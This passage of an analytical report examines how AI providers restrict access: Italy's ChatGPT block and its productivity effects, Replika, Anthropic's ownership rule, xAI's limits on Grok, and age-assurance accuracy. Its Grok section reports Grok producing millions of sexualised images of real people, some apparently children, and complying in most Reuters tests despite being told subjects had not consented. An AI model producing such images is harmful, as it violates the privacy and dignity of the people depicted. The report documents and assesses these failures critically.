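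Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the earlier paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It covered 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the first four working days after it. They found no significant effect on most measures for users as a whole, but the results differed by experience, which they judged by whether a user had opened their GitHub account before 2017.

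Less experienced Italian users produced more after losing ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%, with the largest rise early in the week. Their daily chance of having a project owner accept a code change they had proposed also rose, by 1.2 points from a base of 2.6%, which is low because most people propose no changes on a typical day. Experienced users showed no clear change in overall output, but their daily chance of closing an issue (a logged bug or task) fell by 0.8 points from a base of 2.0%.

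Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot, so losing it saved them time. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also say it may simply have distracted beginners. Both explanations concern the models of early 2023, and losing one of today's far more capable coding tools might well affect beginners differently.

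Some of these findings are stronger than others. When researchers test many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also applied a stricter standard. Beginners' gain in accepted code changes easily met it. Their rise in output became borderline or insignificant, depending on how it was measured, and experienced users' fall in closed issues narrowly missed the usual cut-off. A separate comparison within individual projects did find lower output among experienced Italians, which gives some support to the finding of a decline in that group.

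Even the gain in accepted changes has two weaknesses. The paper treats it as a measure of quality, but a day with no decided proposals counts as zero, so someone who just gets more proposals through will appear to do better work. The researchers also found that beginners' score dipped slightly in Italy, relative to the other countries, in the week before the block. The main comparison used that week as its baseline, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

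*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same block, estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity. The three analyses of the block have thus found a halving, a modest fall, and no overall change but gains for beginners. The halving is the least credible because it holds for only one rare outcome and the researchers who reported it have since superseded it. The safest reading is that the block changed programmers' output modestly over a few days, and that the direction depended on the programmer and the measure of output.

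The Italian data can't show what a complete or lasting loss of AI would do. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list the chatbots Claude and Bard as alternatives, although at the time Google offered Bard only in the United States and Britain. None of the three studies measured whether the block protected anyone's privacy, so they can't establish on their own whether it was worthwhile.

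### Signs of circumvention

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block. They used a synthetic control, a combination of other EU countries whose data closely matched Italy's before the block. The combination's later data gave an estimate of what would have happened in Italy without the block. This method is useful when only one country is affected and no single neighbour is a good match. Its weakness is that anything else unusual in Italy that week would count as an effect of the block.

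On the first working day after the block, Google searches in Italy about VPNs were 52 points above the estimate, on an index that runs to 100. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. People who search for a VPN may not use one, so the researchers also checked use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Use of its ordinary entry points barely changed, but use of its unlisted ones, which are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9%.

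Both measures cover all internet users in Italy and can't show how many people returned to ChatGPT, but they do complicate the productivity results. If some Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the studies compared a partly blocked group with an unblocked one and probably understated the effect of losing access. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so getting around the block may have been easier at home than in the office.

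### Replika's global change

The ChatGPT block was the Garante's second move against a chatbot that year. According to The Verge's *Italian regulators order ChatGPT ban over alleged violation of data privacy laws*, the Garante had acted in February against Replika, a companion chatbot, over its handling of data and its failure to protect minors. The Replika order covered only people in Italy, but within days users elsewhere found that their Replikas no longer took part in erotic role-play, which many adults had paid for.

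The timing suggests that Italy's order led Replika to withdraw the feature worldwide, and it is the main evidence for a link. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters in March 2023 that the change had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with pressure from investors, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. Her denial is hard to test. Replika may have acted everywhere at once because it feared similar orders elsewhere, or it may have planned the change before Italy intervened.

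Users protested strongly, and psychologists later studied how the loss had affected them. In late March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had signed up before 1 February 2023, the users most likely to miss it. The feature had been withdrawn from everyone, but now only people who signed up later were restricted. This did little to address the authority's worry about children, because a sign-up date doesn't show how old or vulnerable a user is.

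### Anthropic's ownership rule

Most of the people OpenAI blocked in Italy just wanted to use ChatGPT. A determined company or government is harder to keep out, because it can set up a legitimate business abroad. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already refused to serve China and some other countries, but said that companies from those places were still getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore would have a Singaporean network address, account and bank card, so it would pass every check in the table above without hiding anything.

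In September 2025 Anthropic extended its location-based rule to cover ownership as well. It now excludes any company controlled by owners from an unsupported country, wherever the company operates. This includes companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in such countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that these companies could use Claude to support military work or train competing models on its answers.

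An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that is right, the gap was large, and customers had been using it openly.

Ownership is harder to check than a network address. A server can look up an address in a fraction of a second, but tracing a company's owners may mean following shareholdings through several countries, some of which keep those records private. A customer could also stay just below the 50% ownership threshold, which leaves Anthropic to judge who controls it. Or it could buy access through an unrelated reseller. The rule works best against established companies whose owners are publicly known, and much less well against new firms created to evade it.

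## Did limiting Grok's image editing by subscription, product and country work?

Anthropic's ownership rule excludes a kind of customer the company considers dangerous. When people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress strangers in photographs, xAI had no such group to exclude because any user could do it.

From late December 2025, users of X, the social network Musk also owns, replied to photographs of women and children and asked Grok's account to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the altered pictures publicly in the same threads. The people pictured included celebrities and ordinary users. In January 2026, xAI and X restricted the feature by subscription, product and country, but kept it running.

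The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways people could reach the feature. They could use the Grok account, which answers in public threads on X, the "Grok on X" chatbot inside the network, or Grok's own app and website. Pictures made with the chatbot, app or website stay private unless the user shares them.

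The Grok account had been able to edit images since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures posted to X, including other people's, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

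### How many of the images were sexual

Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), analysed what Grok's account posted during 24 hours in early January. She identified about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or 85% of the account's images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 such images an hour.

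The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok made over the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January and classified them with the help of AI. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, met that definition. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images the Center believed Grok had made would be sexualised.

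The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and the Center used these to estimate a total of more than 23,000. This figure is less precise because it scales up a small count. Sampling error alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could add to the error.

Conger and colleagues at the Times made their own count with two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not. They ran the models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so it is useful to have a newspaper's separate estimate, made with a different method, that is also in the millions.

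The estimates differ partly because they cover different things; the Times, for example, left out men and children. Oh's figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds in a day, well under half the daily average in the Times's data, so she may have sampled a quieter day or missed some posts.

None of these counts separates images made with consent from those made without it. The Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its total includes any images that people requested of themselves in swimwear. These were probably a small minority. In a sample of posts from the last week of December, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a Paris non-profit, found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok's account were replies to someone else. Even if nine in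 ten of the images in the Times's count were harmless, about 180,000 harmful ones would remain.

### The January measures

X says it began its crisis protocol on 28 December. The first restriction came 11 days later, on 8 January, and most news outlets reported it on the 9th. Users without a paid X subscription who asked Grok's account for an image now got a reply inviting them to subscribe.

The limit covered only requests to that account. Free users could still edit pictures elsewhere on X, according to TechSpot (2026), and could generate them in Grok's separate app, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

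On 14 January X announced two further measures, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Grok's account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for anyone, including subscribers. X also introduced a geoblock that prevented all users in places where such images are illegal, including Britain, from generating them through Grok's account or Grok on X.

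xAI later gave the Canadian commissioner a broader account of what it had done. It said that on 8 January, the day of the subscriber limit, it had also stopped Grok's account from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. On 14 January it had extended this patch to the other two surfaces, for all users.

| Surface | Subscriber limit, 8 January | Block on revealing edits of real people, announced 14 January | Geoblock, 14 January | What stayed open |
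|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Applied | Applied to everyone | Applied | Other image requests, for subscribers |
| Grok on X and the network's editing tools | Did not apply | X announced nothing; xAI later said it had added a similar block | Applied | Editing by free users; testers in Britain still obtained sexualised edits |
| Grok's own app and website | Did not apply | X announced nothing; xAI later said it had added a similar block | Did not apply | Editing by free users, and sexual images made in private |

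X and xAI restricted Grok's account on X most tightly because the public could see the abuse there. But the "Edit Image" button that xAI added in December took people from X to Grok's website, which had the fewest announced limits.

Before the scandal, xAI had not assessed the privacy risks of Grok's account separately. It told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account was "an alternative means of access" to existing functions. The commissioner replied that the account was riskier because everyone in a thread sees what it posts. Both points matter when a company decides where to restrict a feature. Closing the account stopped Grok from publishing the pictures where the victim's friends and colleagues would see them, but people could still make the same pictures elsewhere and post them themselves.

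### The argument over the subscriber limit

The main argument for the subscriber limit was that people who pay are easier to trace. X has a card number for each of them, which could lead the police to someone using a false name. xAI had argued similarly in its earlier privacy assessment that limiting use by people who had not logged in would tie most abuse to accounts it could block. The company also needs to know who users are to sue them. It has sued at least three whom it accuses of making abusive images, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026).

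A fee also deters people who are only joining a trend. Conger and colleagues reported that the limit significantly reduced the number of images.

Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, doubted that payment records would identify abusers, since people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He told Nolan that the approach could at best find offenders after they had made an image, and would leave the model unchanged. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, had found sexualised images of herself on X, including some that she said showed her as a minor. She said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so such a limit would not have stopped them.

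Others objected to charging at all. Nolan reports that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change had merely made producing unlawful images "a premium service". 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* put the price at $8 a month and called the limit an attempt to make money from the abuse. The number of people who subscribed to keep using the feature is unknown, so the size of any profit is also unknown.

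The limit's design weakens the case for it more than any of these objections do. Requests to Grok's account were public posts tied to an X account, so there was already some record of who made them. X and xAI kept image editing free on the private surfaces, where outsiders had much less evidence of who made a request, so someone worried about being traced could use Grok's own app without paying.

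Also, tracing people deters them only if they might be punished. In Britain, making these images without consent can be a crime. In the United States, the Take It Down Act may cover full nudity and explicit sex acts, but it is less clear whether it covers a picture of a colleague in a bikini.

### What testers found afterwards

In late December, around half of the images sampled from Grok's public account showed people in minimal attire, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). By 13 and 14 January, the share was under 10%.

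The subscriber limit probably doesn't explain most of that fall. It would reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the proportion of revealing ones only if subscribers asked for milder pictures than free users did, and there is no obvious reason they would. The patch xAI says it applied the same day is a better explanation, since it would block sexual requests and let others through. Some users may also have lost interest as the trend passed.

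X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner pointed out that X had not given the starting number. If that number was close to outside estimates, many images remained.

Grok's website and app, where use is private, changed much less. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that Grok could produce far more explicit images there than on X. Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content. Some of that content may have shown invented people or consenting adults.

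*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether Grok would alter pictures of real people without their consent. After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok a series of prompts, using photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They told Grok that the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

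In the reporters' first round of tests, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts, the drop could be due to chance.

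Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to three competing products, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Preventing this behaviour was therefore possible in January 2026, at least for requests as blunt as these.

xAI's patch seems to have worked unevenly. The Verge tested Grok in Britain, where X had imposed its geoblock, and could still use free accounts to get sexualised edits of real women. Grok also made pictures of men in bikinis there. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports the same problem with images of men.

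None of the measures removed images that already existed. On 15 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate checked the sexualised pictures of children in its sample and found 29% still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X deleted a post, the image stayed available to anyone with its direct URL.

### National blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 10 January, Malaysia did the same a day later, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. The subscriber limit was already in force when Indonesia and Malaysia acted. Fortune (2026) reported that regulators in both countries considered the existing controls inadequate, and that Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and judged their replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance".

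The governments presented their blocks as temporary. According to the Lowy Institute, they would restore access once the companies showed they were complying with local law and had stronger safeguards.

Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia lifted their blocks on Grok within weeks. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three had restored access after X agreed to take safety measures. The dates for Indonesia and the Philippines are uncertain, since AFP (2026) reported on 1 February that Indonesia was only then restoring access, and Marketing-Interactive wrote at about the same time that the Philippines might lift its ban. Malaysia said it had confirmed that X had put additional measures in place. Indonesia said it would keep checking whether the measures worked, and would block Grok again if they didn't.

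The blocks gave X a reason to negotiate, as Italy's order had given OpenAI. Italy had published a list of specific measures, but the Southeast Asian governments appear to have accepted more general commitments. Reuters obtained its 29 images from 43 attempts around the time these blocks were ending. Its results show that xAI had not fixed the problem everywhere, but they don't show what a user in Kuala Lumpur could have produced, because the reporters were not in Southeast Asia.

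A national block also fails to protect people in that country from users elsewhere. Indonesia's block stopped people in Indonesia from using Grok, but a man in another country could still take an Indonesian woman's photograph from X and have Grok undress her. X's own geoblock has the same flaw because it applies according to where the person making the image is, so whether it protects a British woman depends on her abuser's location.

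### Canada's findings and the American lawsuits

In June 2026 Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of prominent women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the images Wired identified. The finding shows that the company had not cleared its site of such images, but some of them may predate the January measures.

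The Canadian commissioner published his findings on 11 June. He concluded that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies had argued that their users were mainly responsible for what they generated.

In his preliminary findings, the commissioner had recommended a feature withdrawal, in which the companies would suspend Grok's image model on all their products until they could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies replied that a suspension was not warranted and described further measures. They had improved the detection of requests to alter clothing and extended the subscriber limit to Grok's own app and website. Free users there could no longer generate images in the dedicated image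 section and could generate only a limited number in ordinary chats.

The commissioner welcomed the new safeguards but left the complaint unresolved because he found that the companies had still not shown that the safeguards worked. He could do little more because he has no power to issue orders, as the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) noted in a news release. The companies promised him quarterly reports and independent audits.

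Those reports could fill a large gap in the evidence. The best estimates of the abuse come from Grok's public account, because researchers could collect its posts. They can't collect private chats, and xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images made in its own app and on its website. If the January measures moved abuse from the account to the app, the public figures would improve even if the total had barely changed.

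On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the subscriber limit didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). The state also says X's January statements about its new safeguards were false or misleading, because people could still make the images in Grok's own app and on its website. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, repayment of any resulting profits and an order against further violations.

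The company replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. No court has ruled on the claims. Both lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about how well the measures worked.

The European Commission opened an investigation in January. It was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published an analysis of it, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that same week.

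### Why a limit on users fits this harm poorly

Taking image editing away from free users of X doesn't protect them, because any subscriber can still use their photographs, and they may be victims themselves. An age limit on a companion chatbot at least protects the teenagers it keeps out.

A subscriber limit may even raise the share of users who intend harm, because someone determined to humiliate a former partner has more reason to pay than someone editing pictures for fun. Even a 95% cut in the output that Oh measured would have left Grok's account posting about 335 sexualised images an hour, more than four times the average for the next five websites.

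Refusing free users takes much less work than changing how a model responds, so speed could justify the limit as a stopgap. If X had refused them on every surface on 28 December, it might have prevented a large part of the surge. But refusing everyone would have been just as quick, as Meta's withdrawal of its Instagram tagging option shows. xAI could have switched off edits of photographs of real people while it worked on a patch, though this would have disappointed people who wanted harmless changes to their own pictures.

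Excluding users makes more sense when a provider has evidence against particular people. X suspended accounts that repeatedly or flagrantly broke its rules and reported some to the police. Suspending an account can stop a known abuser, at least until he opens another one, but only after he has harmed someone.

The provider could instead restrict whose pictures the tool will edit. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* says that attorneys general from 35 American states, territories and the District of Columbia asked xAI to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content. Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* reported that they also wanted safeguards that did more than put the images behind a paywall. Such a control would protect a woman from both subscribers and free users,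 wherever they live. It would work best for pictures she had posted on X herself. If someone uploaded a photograph of her to Grok's own app, xAI would have to recognise her face to know that she had refused. If she had never used X, it would have no record of her wishes.

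## How does a company identify the restricted users, and how often is it wrong?

A network address can reveal a user's country but not their age, so companies that restrict minors need age assurance, meaning any method of establishing how old someone is. A typed birth date is quick to give but easy to fake. A passport is much harder to fake, but many people don't want to show one to use a chatbot. Companies therefore tend to run a light check on everyone and ask only some users for stronger proof.

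### Birth dates and signals from parents

In the simplest check, the user enters a birth date when opening an account, and the company restricts anyone whose date makes them under 18. This fails when a child enters an earlier year, because the company can't tell that entry from a true one. Adults are wrongly restricted only if they mistype the year, so nearly all the errors are minors the company fails to restrict.

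A parent can supply the age instead, by entering a birth date when setting up the child's phone account. The phone's software or app store then passes an age range to apps that request it. Apple introduced such a tool in 2025. A chatbot company that used it could learn, for example, that a user was between 13 and 15 without learning the birth date.

The signal's accuracy depends on the account signed in on the device. A child who inherits a parent's old phone, still signed in as the parent, will appear to be an adult, and a chatbot opened in a web browser may get no signal. How often these failures happen depends on how families set up their devices, which the chatbot company can't see.

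### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI also use age prediction, which can find minors who have given an adult's birth date. A developer typically trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it has reason to trust, so that the model learns which patterns of use separate minors from adults. The model then scores every other account on how likely its user is to be under 18, and the company treats users who score above a chosen threshold as minors.

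OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists as signals the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user discusses. Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may suddenly get the teen version.

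Meta said in 2021 that its software also looked at birthday greetings and the ages mentioned in them. Character.AI combined its own model with outside tools, including some from Persona, an identity verification company that OpenAI also uses.

These signals are only loosely related to age. A teacher preparing algebra lessons or a father helping with homework may ask similar questions to a fifteen-year-old, and so could be mistaken for a minor. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* describes the opposite mistake, in which a child uses a shared family computer and inherits the "adult" profile from earlier use. The model may then give a confident but wrong score, and the mistake can't be detected from the score itself.

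OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect", but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. The best available figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate up to 12 million of them would be mistaken for adults.

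The true number was probably lower, because some of those teenagers had given their real age, so the system didn't need to predict it. The report also omits how many adults the system misclassified as minors. Without that number, the 12% isn't enough to judge how good the system is, since a company could miss almost no minors by flagging almost everyone.

Neither Meta nor Character.AI gave an error rate when it announced its restriction on minors. Meta's worldwide pause therefore depended partly on software whose accuracy outsiders couldn't judge.

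Academic work gives some idea of how much a person's writing reveals about their age. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what teenagers post on Reddit about companion chatbots. To find posts that teenagers had probably written, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It treated a stated age as strong evidence, mentions of school, exams or parents as supporting evidence, and slang as weak evidence.

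In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as a teenager's, but it found only 74% of the teenagers' posts. Nobody verified the writers' ages, so these figures measure how well the model judged the text of a post, not how well it guessed a person's age. OpenAI has months of a user's activity, which should make its task easier. But its task may also be harder in one way, because people asking for a recipe may mention their age or school less often than people writing about their attachment to a chatbot.

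### Estimating age from a face

Face estimation requires only a selfie. Software trained on pictures of people of known age estimates the user's age, and the company compares the estimate with a threshold. Estimates are often off by two or three years, so a company that wants to exclude under-18s may set the threshold well above 18. Under a policy called Challenge 25, the company accepts anyone the software estimates to be 25 or older and asks everyone else for another proof of age.

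The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public test of software that estimates age from photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. For the immigration office photographs, the table gives the share of people each algorithm judged to be 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

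| Algorithm | Aged 14 | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 (fewest 17-year-olds passed) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| AIlu 001 (most 17-year-olds passed) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The best algorithm wrongly passed about 2% of 17-year-olds, the median about 8%, and the worst more than half, so a company's choice of supplier matters a great deal. Fourteen-year-olds are much easier to catch than 17-year-olds, which helps if younger children are also the ones a chatbot is most likely to harm.

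A threshold that wrongly passes few minors also fails many young adults. If the age limit is 18, every 20-year-old should pass, but with a threshold of 25, Idemia's algorithm would pass only 10.2% of them, and the rest would need another proof of age. Raising the threshold to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who wrongly pass from 1.9% to 0.7%, but it also cuts the share of 20-year-olds who pass to 3.3%.

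Later results are hard to compare with these. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate (the share of minors judged old enough) in a Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The article doesn't say which ages the figure covers, so it may not be an improvement on Idemia's 1.9%. The best supplier also depends on the task. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that in an earlier round Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, while Idemia did best at Challenge 25.

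Age may be harder to estimate from a bedroom selfie than from an immigration office photograph. Among people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's newest algorithm in the 2025 update was off by 3.3 years on average for the office photographs and by 4.3 years for webcam pictures from border crossings, which had worse lighting and head angles. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test cosmetics, disguises or live sessions in which a person can try again.

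### Errors that differ between groups

Error rates differ widely by sex and region of birth, which NIST's averages don't show. Yoti's newest algorithm judged 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia to be 25 or older, but 2% of the boys. An algorithm from Innovatrics made the same error for 17% of girls born in East Africa, 2% of boys born there, and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Hanaoka and colleagues found higher error rates for girls than for boys with most algorithms.

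A company that used such software would protect girls less well than boys, because more girls would pass as adults. Women might benefit, since software that overestimates their age sends fewer of them for further checks. In a May 2026 result that fits this pattern, an algorithm sold under the name Onfido wrongly judged 6.0% of women over the age limit to be under it, compared with 12.8% of men (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update reports that gaps between groups are narrowing among the newest algorithms.

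OpenAI has given no comparable breakdown for its predictions from behaviour, which may wrongly flag different groups. Adults who study, teach or keep unusual hours could be flagged more often than others. Outside testers would need a large set of accounts whose owners' ages are known, and only the company has one.

### Checking an identity document

A document check relies on an official birth date rather than an estimate of age from a face. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other accepted ID, and usually takes a selfie. The verifier reads the birth date and compares any selfie with the photo on the document, to check that a child hasn't borrowed a parent's ID.

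An ID check can still go wrong if the document is forged, the photograph is blurred or the system misjudges whether two faces match. Adults without an accepted document can't use this method. A successful check shows only who was holding the phone at the time, and someone else in the household may use the account afterwards. OpenAI doesn't publish how many adults fail Persona's check or how many minors pass it.

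### From a prediction to an appeal

OpenAI combines several of these methods in a fixed order, as its help page explains:

1. The prediction model scores the account, even if the user has already given an adult's birth date.
2. If the user seems to be under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
3. An adult who objects goes to Persona, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both.
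4. Persona tells OpenAI the result. If the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

The restriction applies before users prove their age, so a wrongly flagged adult has the teen version until an appeal succeeds. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been given teenagers' restrictions and resented having to give up privacy to remove them. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) says that a similar system on YouTube had wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts. Neither report gives a number, so they show that the errors happen but not how often.

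Complaints are also skewed toward adults wrongly placed in the teen version, because a fifteen-year-old misclassified as an adult has little reason to report the error. A company that judged its system by complaints might therefore flag fewer users when it should flag more.

The appeal works least well for adults just over 18, who are the most likely to need it. A 19-year-old student probably uses a chatbot much as a 17-year-old does, so age prediction is likely to flag her. If she then takes a selfie, software strict enough to reject most 17-year-olds will often reject her too, and she will need an identity document. How often this happens at OpenAI is unknown. Persona was not among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results, and OpenAI hasn't published the threshold for its selfie check.

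### Why so many flagged users are adults

Even a fairly accurate system can wrongly flag many adults as minors, because adults usually outnumber minors. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It catches 90,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so a third of the 135,000 flagged accounts belong to adults.

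In general, let *m* be the share of accounts that belong to minors, *r* the share of minors caught and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged. Then:

adult share of flagged accounts = (1 − *m*) × *f* ÷ [*m* × *r* + (1 − *m*) × *f*]

In the example, adults make up 0.045 ÷ (0.09 + 0.045), or one third, of the flagged group. This share depends heavily on how many of the service's users are minors. If only 2% of accounts belonged to minors, adults would make up 73% of the group flagged by the same software. On a homework service where half the users were minors, they would make up about 5%.

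The Reddit study shows why a model that identifies teenagers accurately in one set of users may be less accurate in another. Its published figures imply that teenagers wrote about 31% of the test posts and that the model wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the others. If teenagers had written only 10% of the posts, the share of flagged posts that were really teenagers' would have fallen from 95% to about 84% at the same error rates.

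A company can raise or lower the threshold, but it can't change how many of its users are minors. The middle row below repeats the worked example. The other two rows use invented figures to show the typical effect of a higher or lower threshold on the same million accounts.

| An account is flagged when a minor is | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adult share of flagged accounts |
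|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Fairly likely | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Merely possible | 98,000 | 2,000 | 180,000 | 65% |

Each time the company lowers the threshold, it flags more adults for each additional minor it catches. Going from the first row to the second catches 20,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or fewer than two adults per extra minor. Going from the second to the third catches only 8,000 more minors and flags 135,000 more adults, or about 17 per extra minor. A better model would improve these numbers, but with any given model the company has to choose between missing more minors and flagging more adults.

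Appeals reduce the harm to adults but don't remove it. If two-thirds of the 45,000 flagged adults in the middle row appealed successfully, 15,000 would remain restricted. Some of them wouldn't mind, but others might lack a suitable document or not want to send a stranger a picture of their face.

### Treating doubtful cases as minors

OpenAI told Fortune (2025) in October 2025 that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version whenever it couldn't confidently confirm a user's age, and the company repeated the policy when age prediction launched. A user's stated age can lead to restriction but can't prevent it, because claiming to be an adult doesn't cancel a prediction of under 18.

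As written, Meta's rule for its AI characters was less strict, because users kept access unless Meta had reason to think they were teenagers. The practical difference between the two policies depends on how much suspicion Meta required and how much confidence OpenAI requires, and neither company has published its threshold.

The case for restricting users whose age is in doubt is that missing a minor is worse than restricting an adult. A company that thinks it is nine times as harmful should flag any account with more than a 10% chance of belonging to a minor, even though most accounts near that line belong to adults. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should flag only accounts with more than a 50% chance. These thresholds assume that the model's scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about one in ten accounts with a 10% score belongs to a minor.

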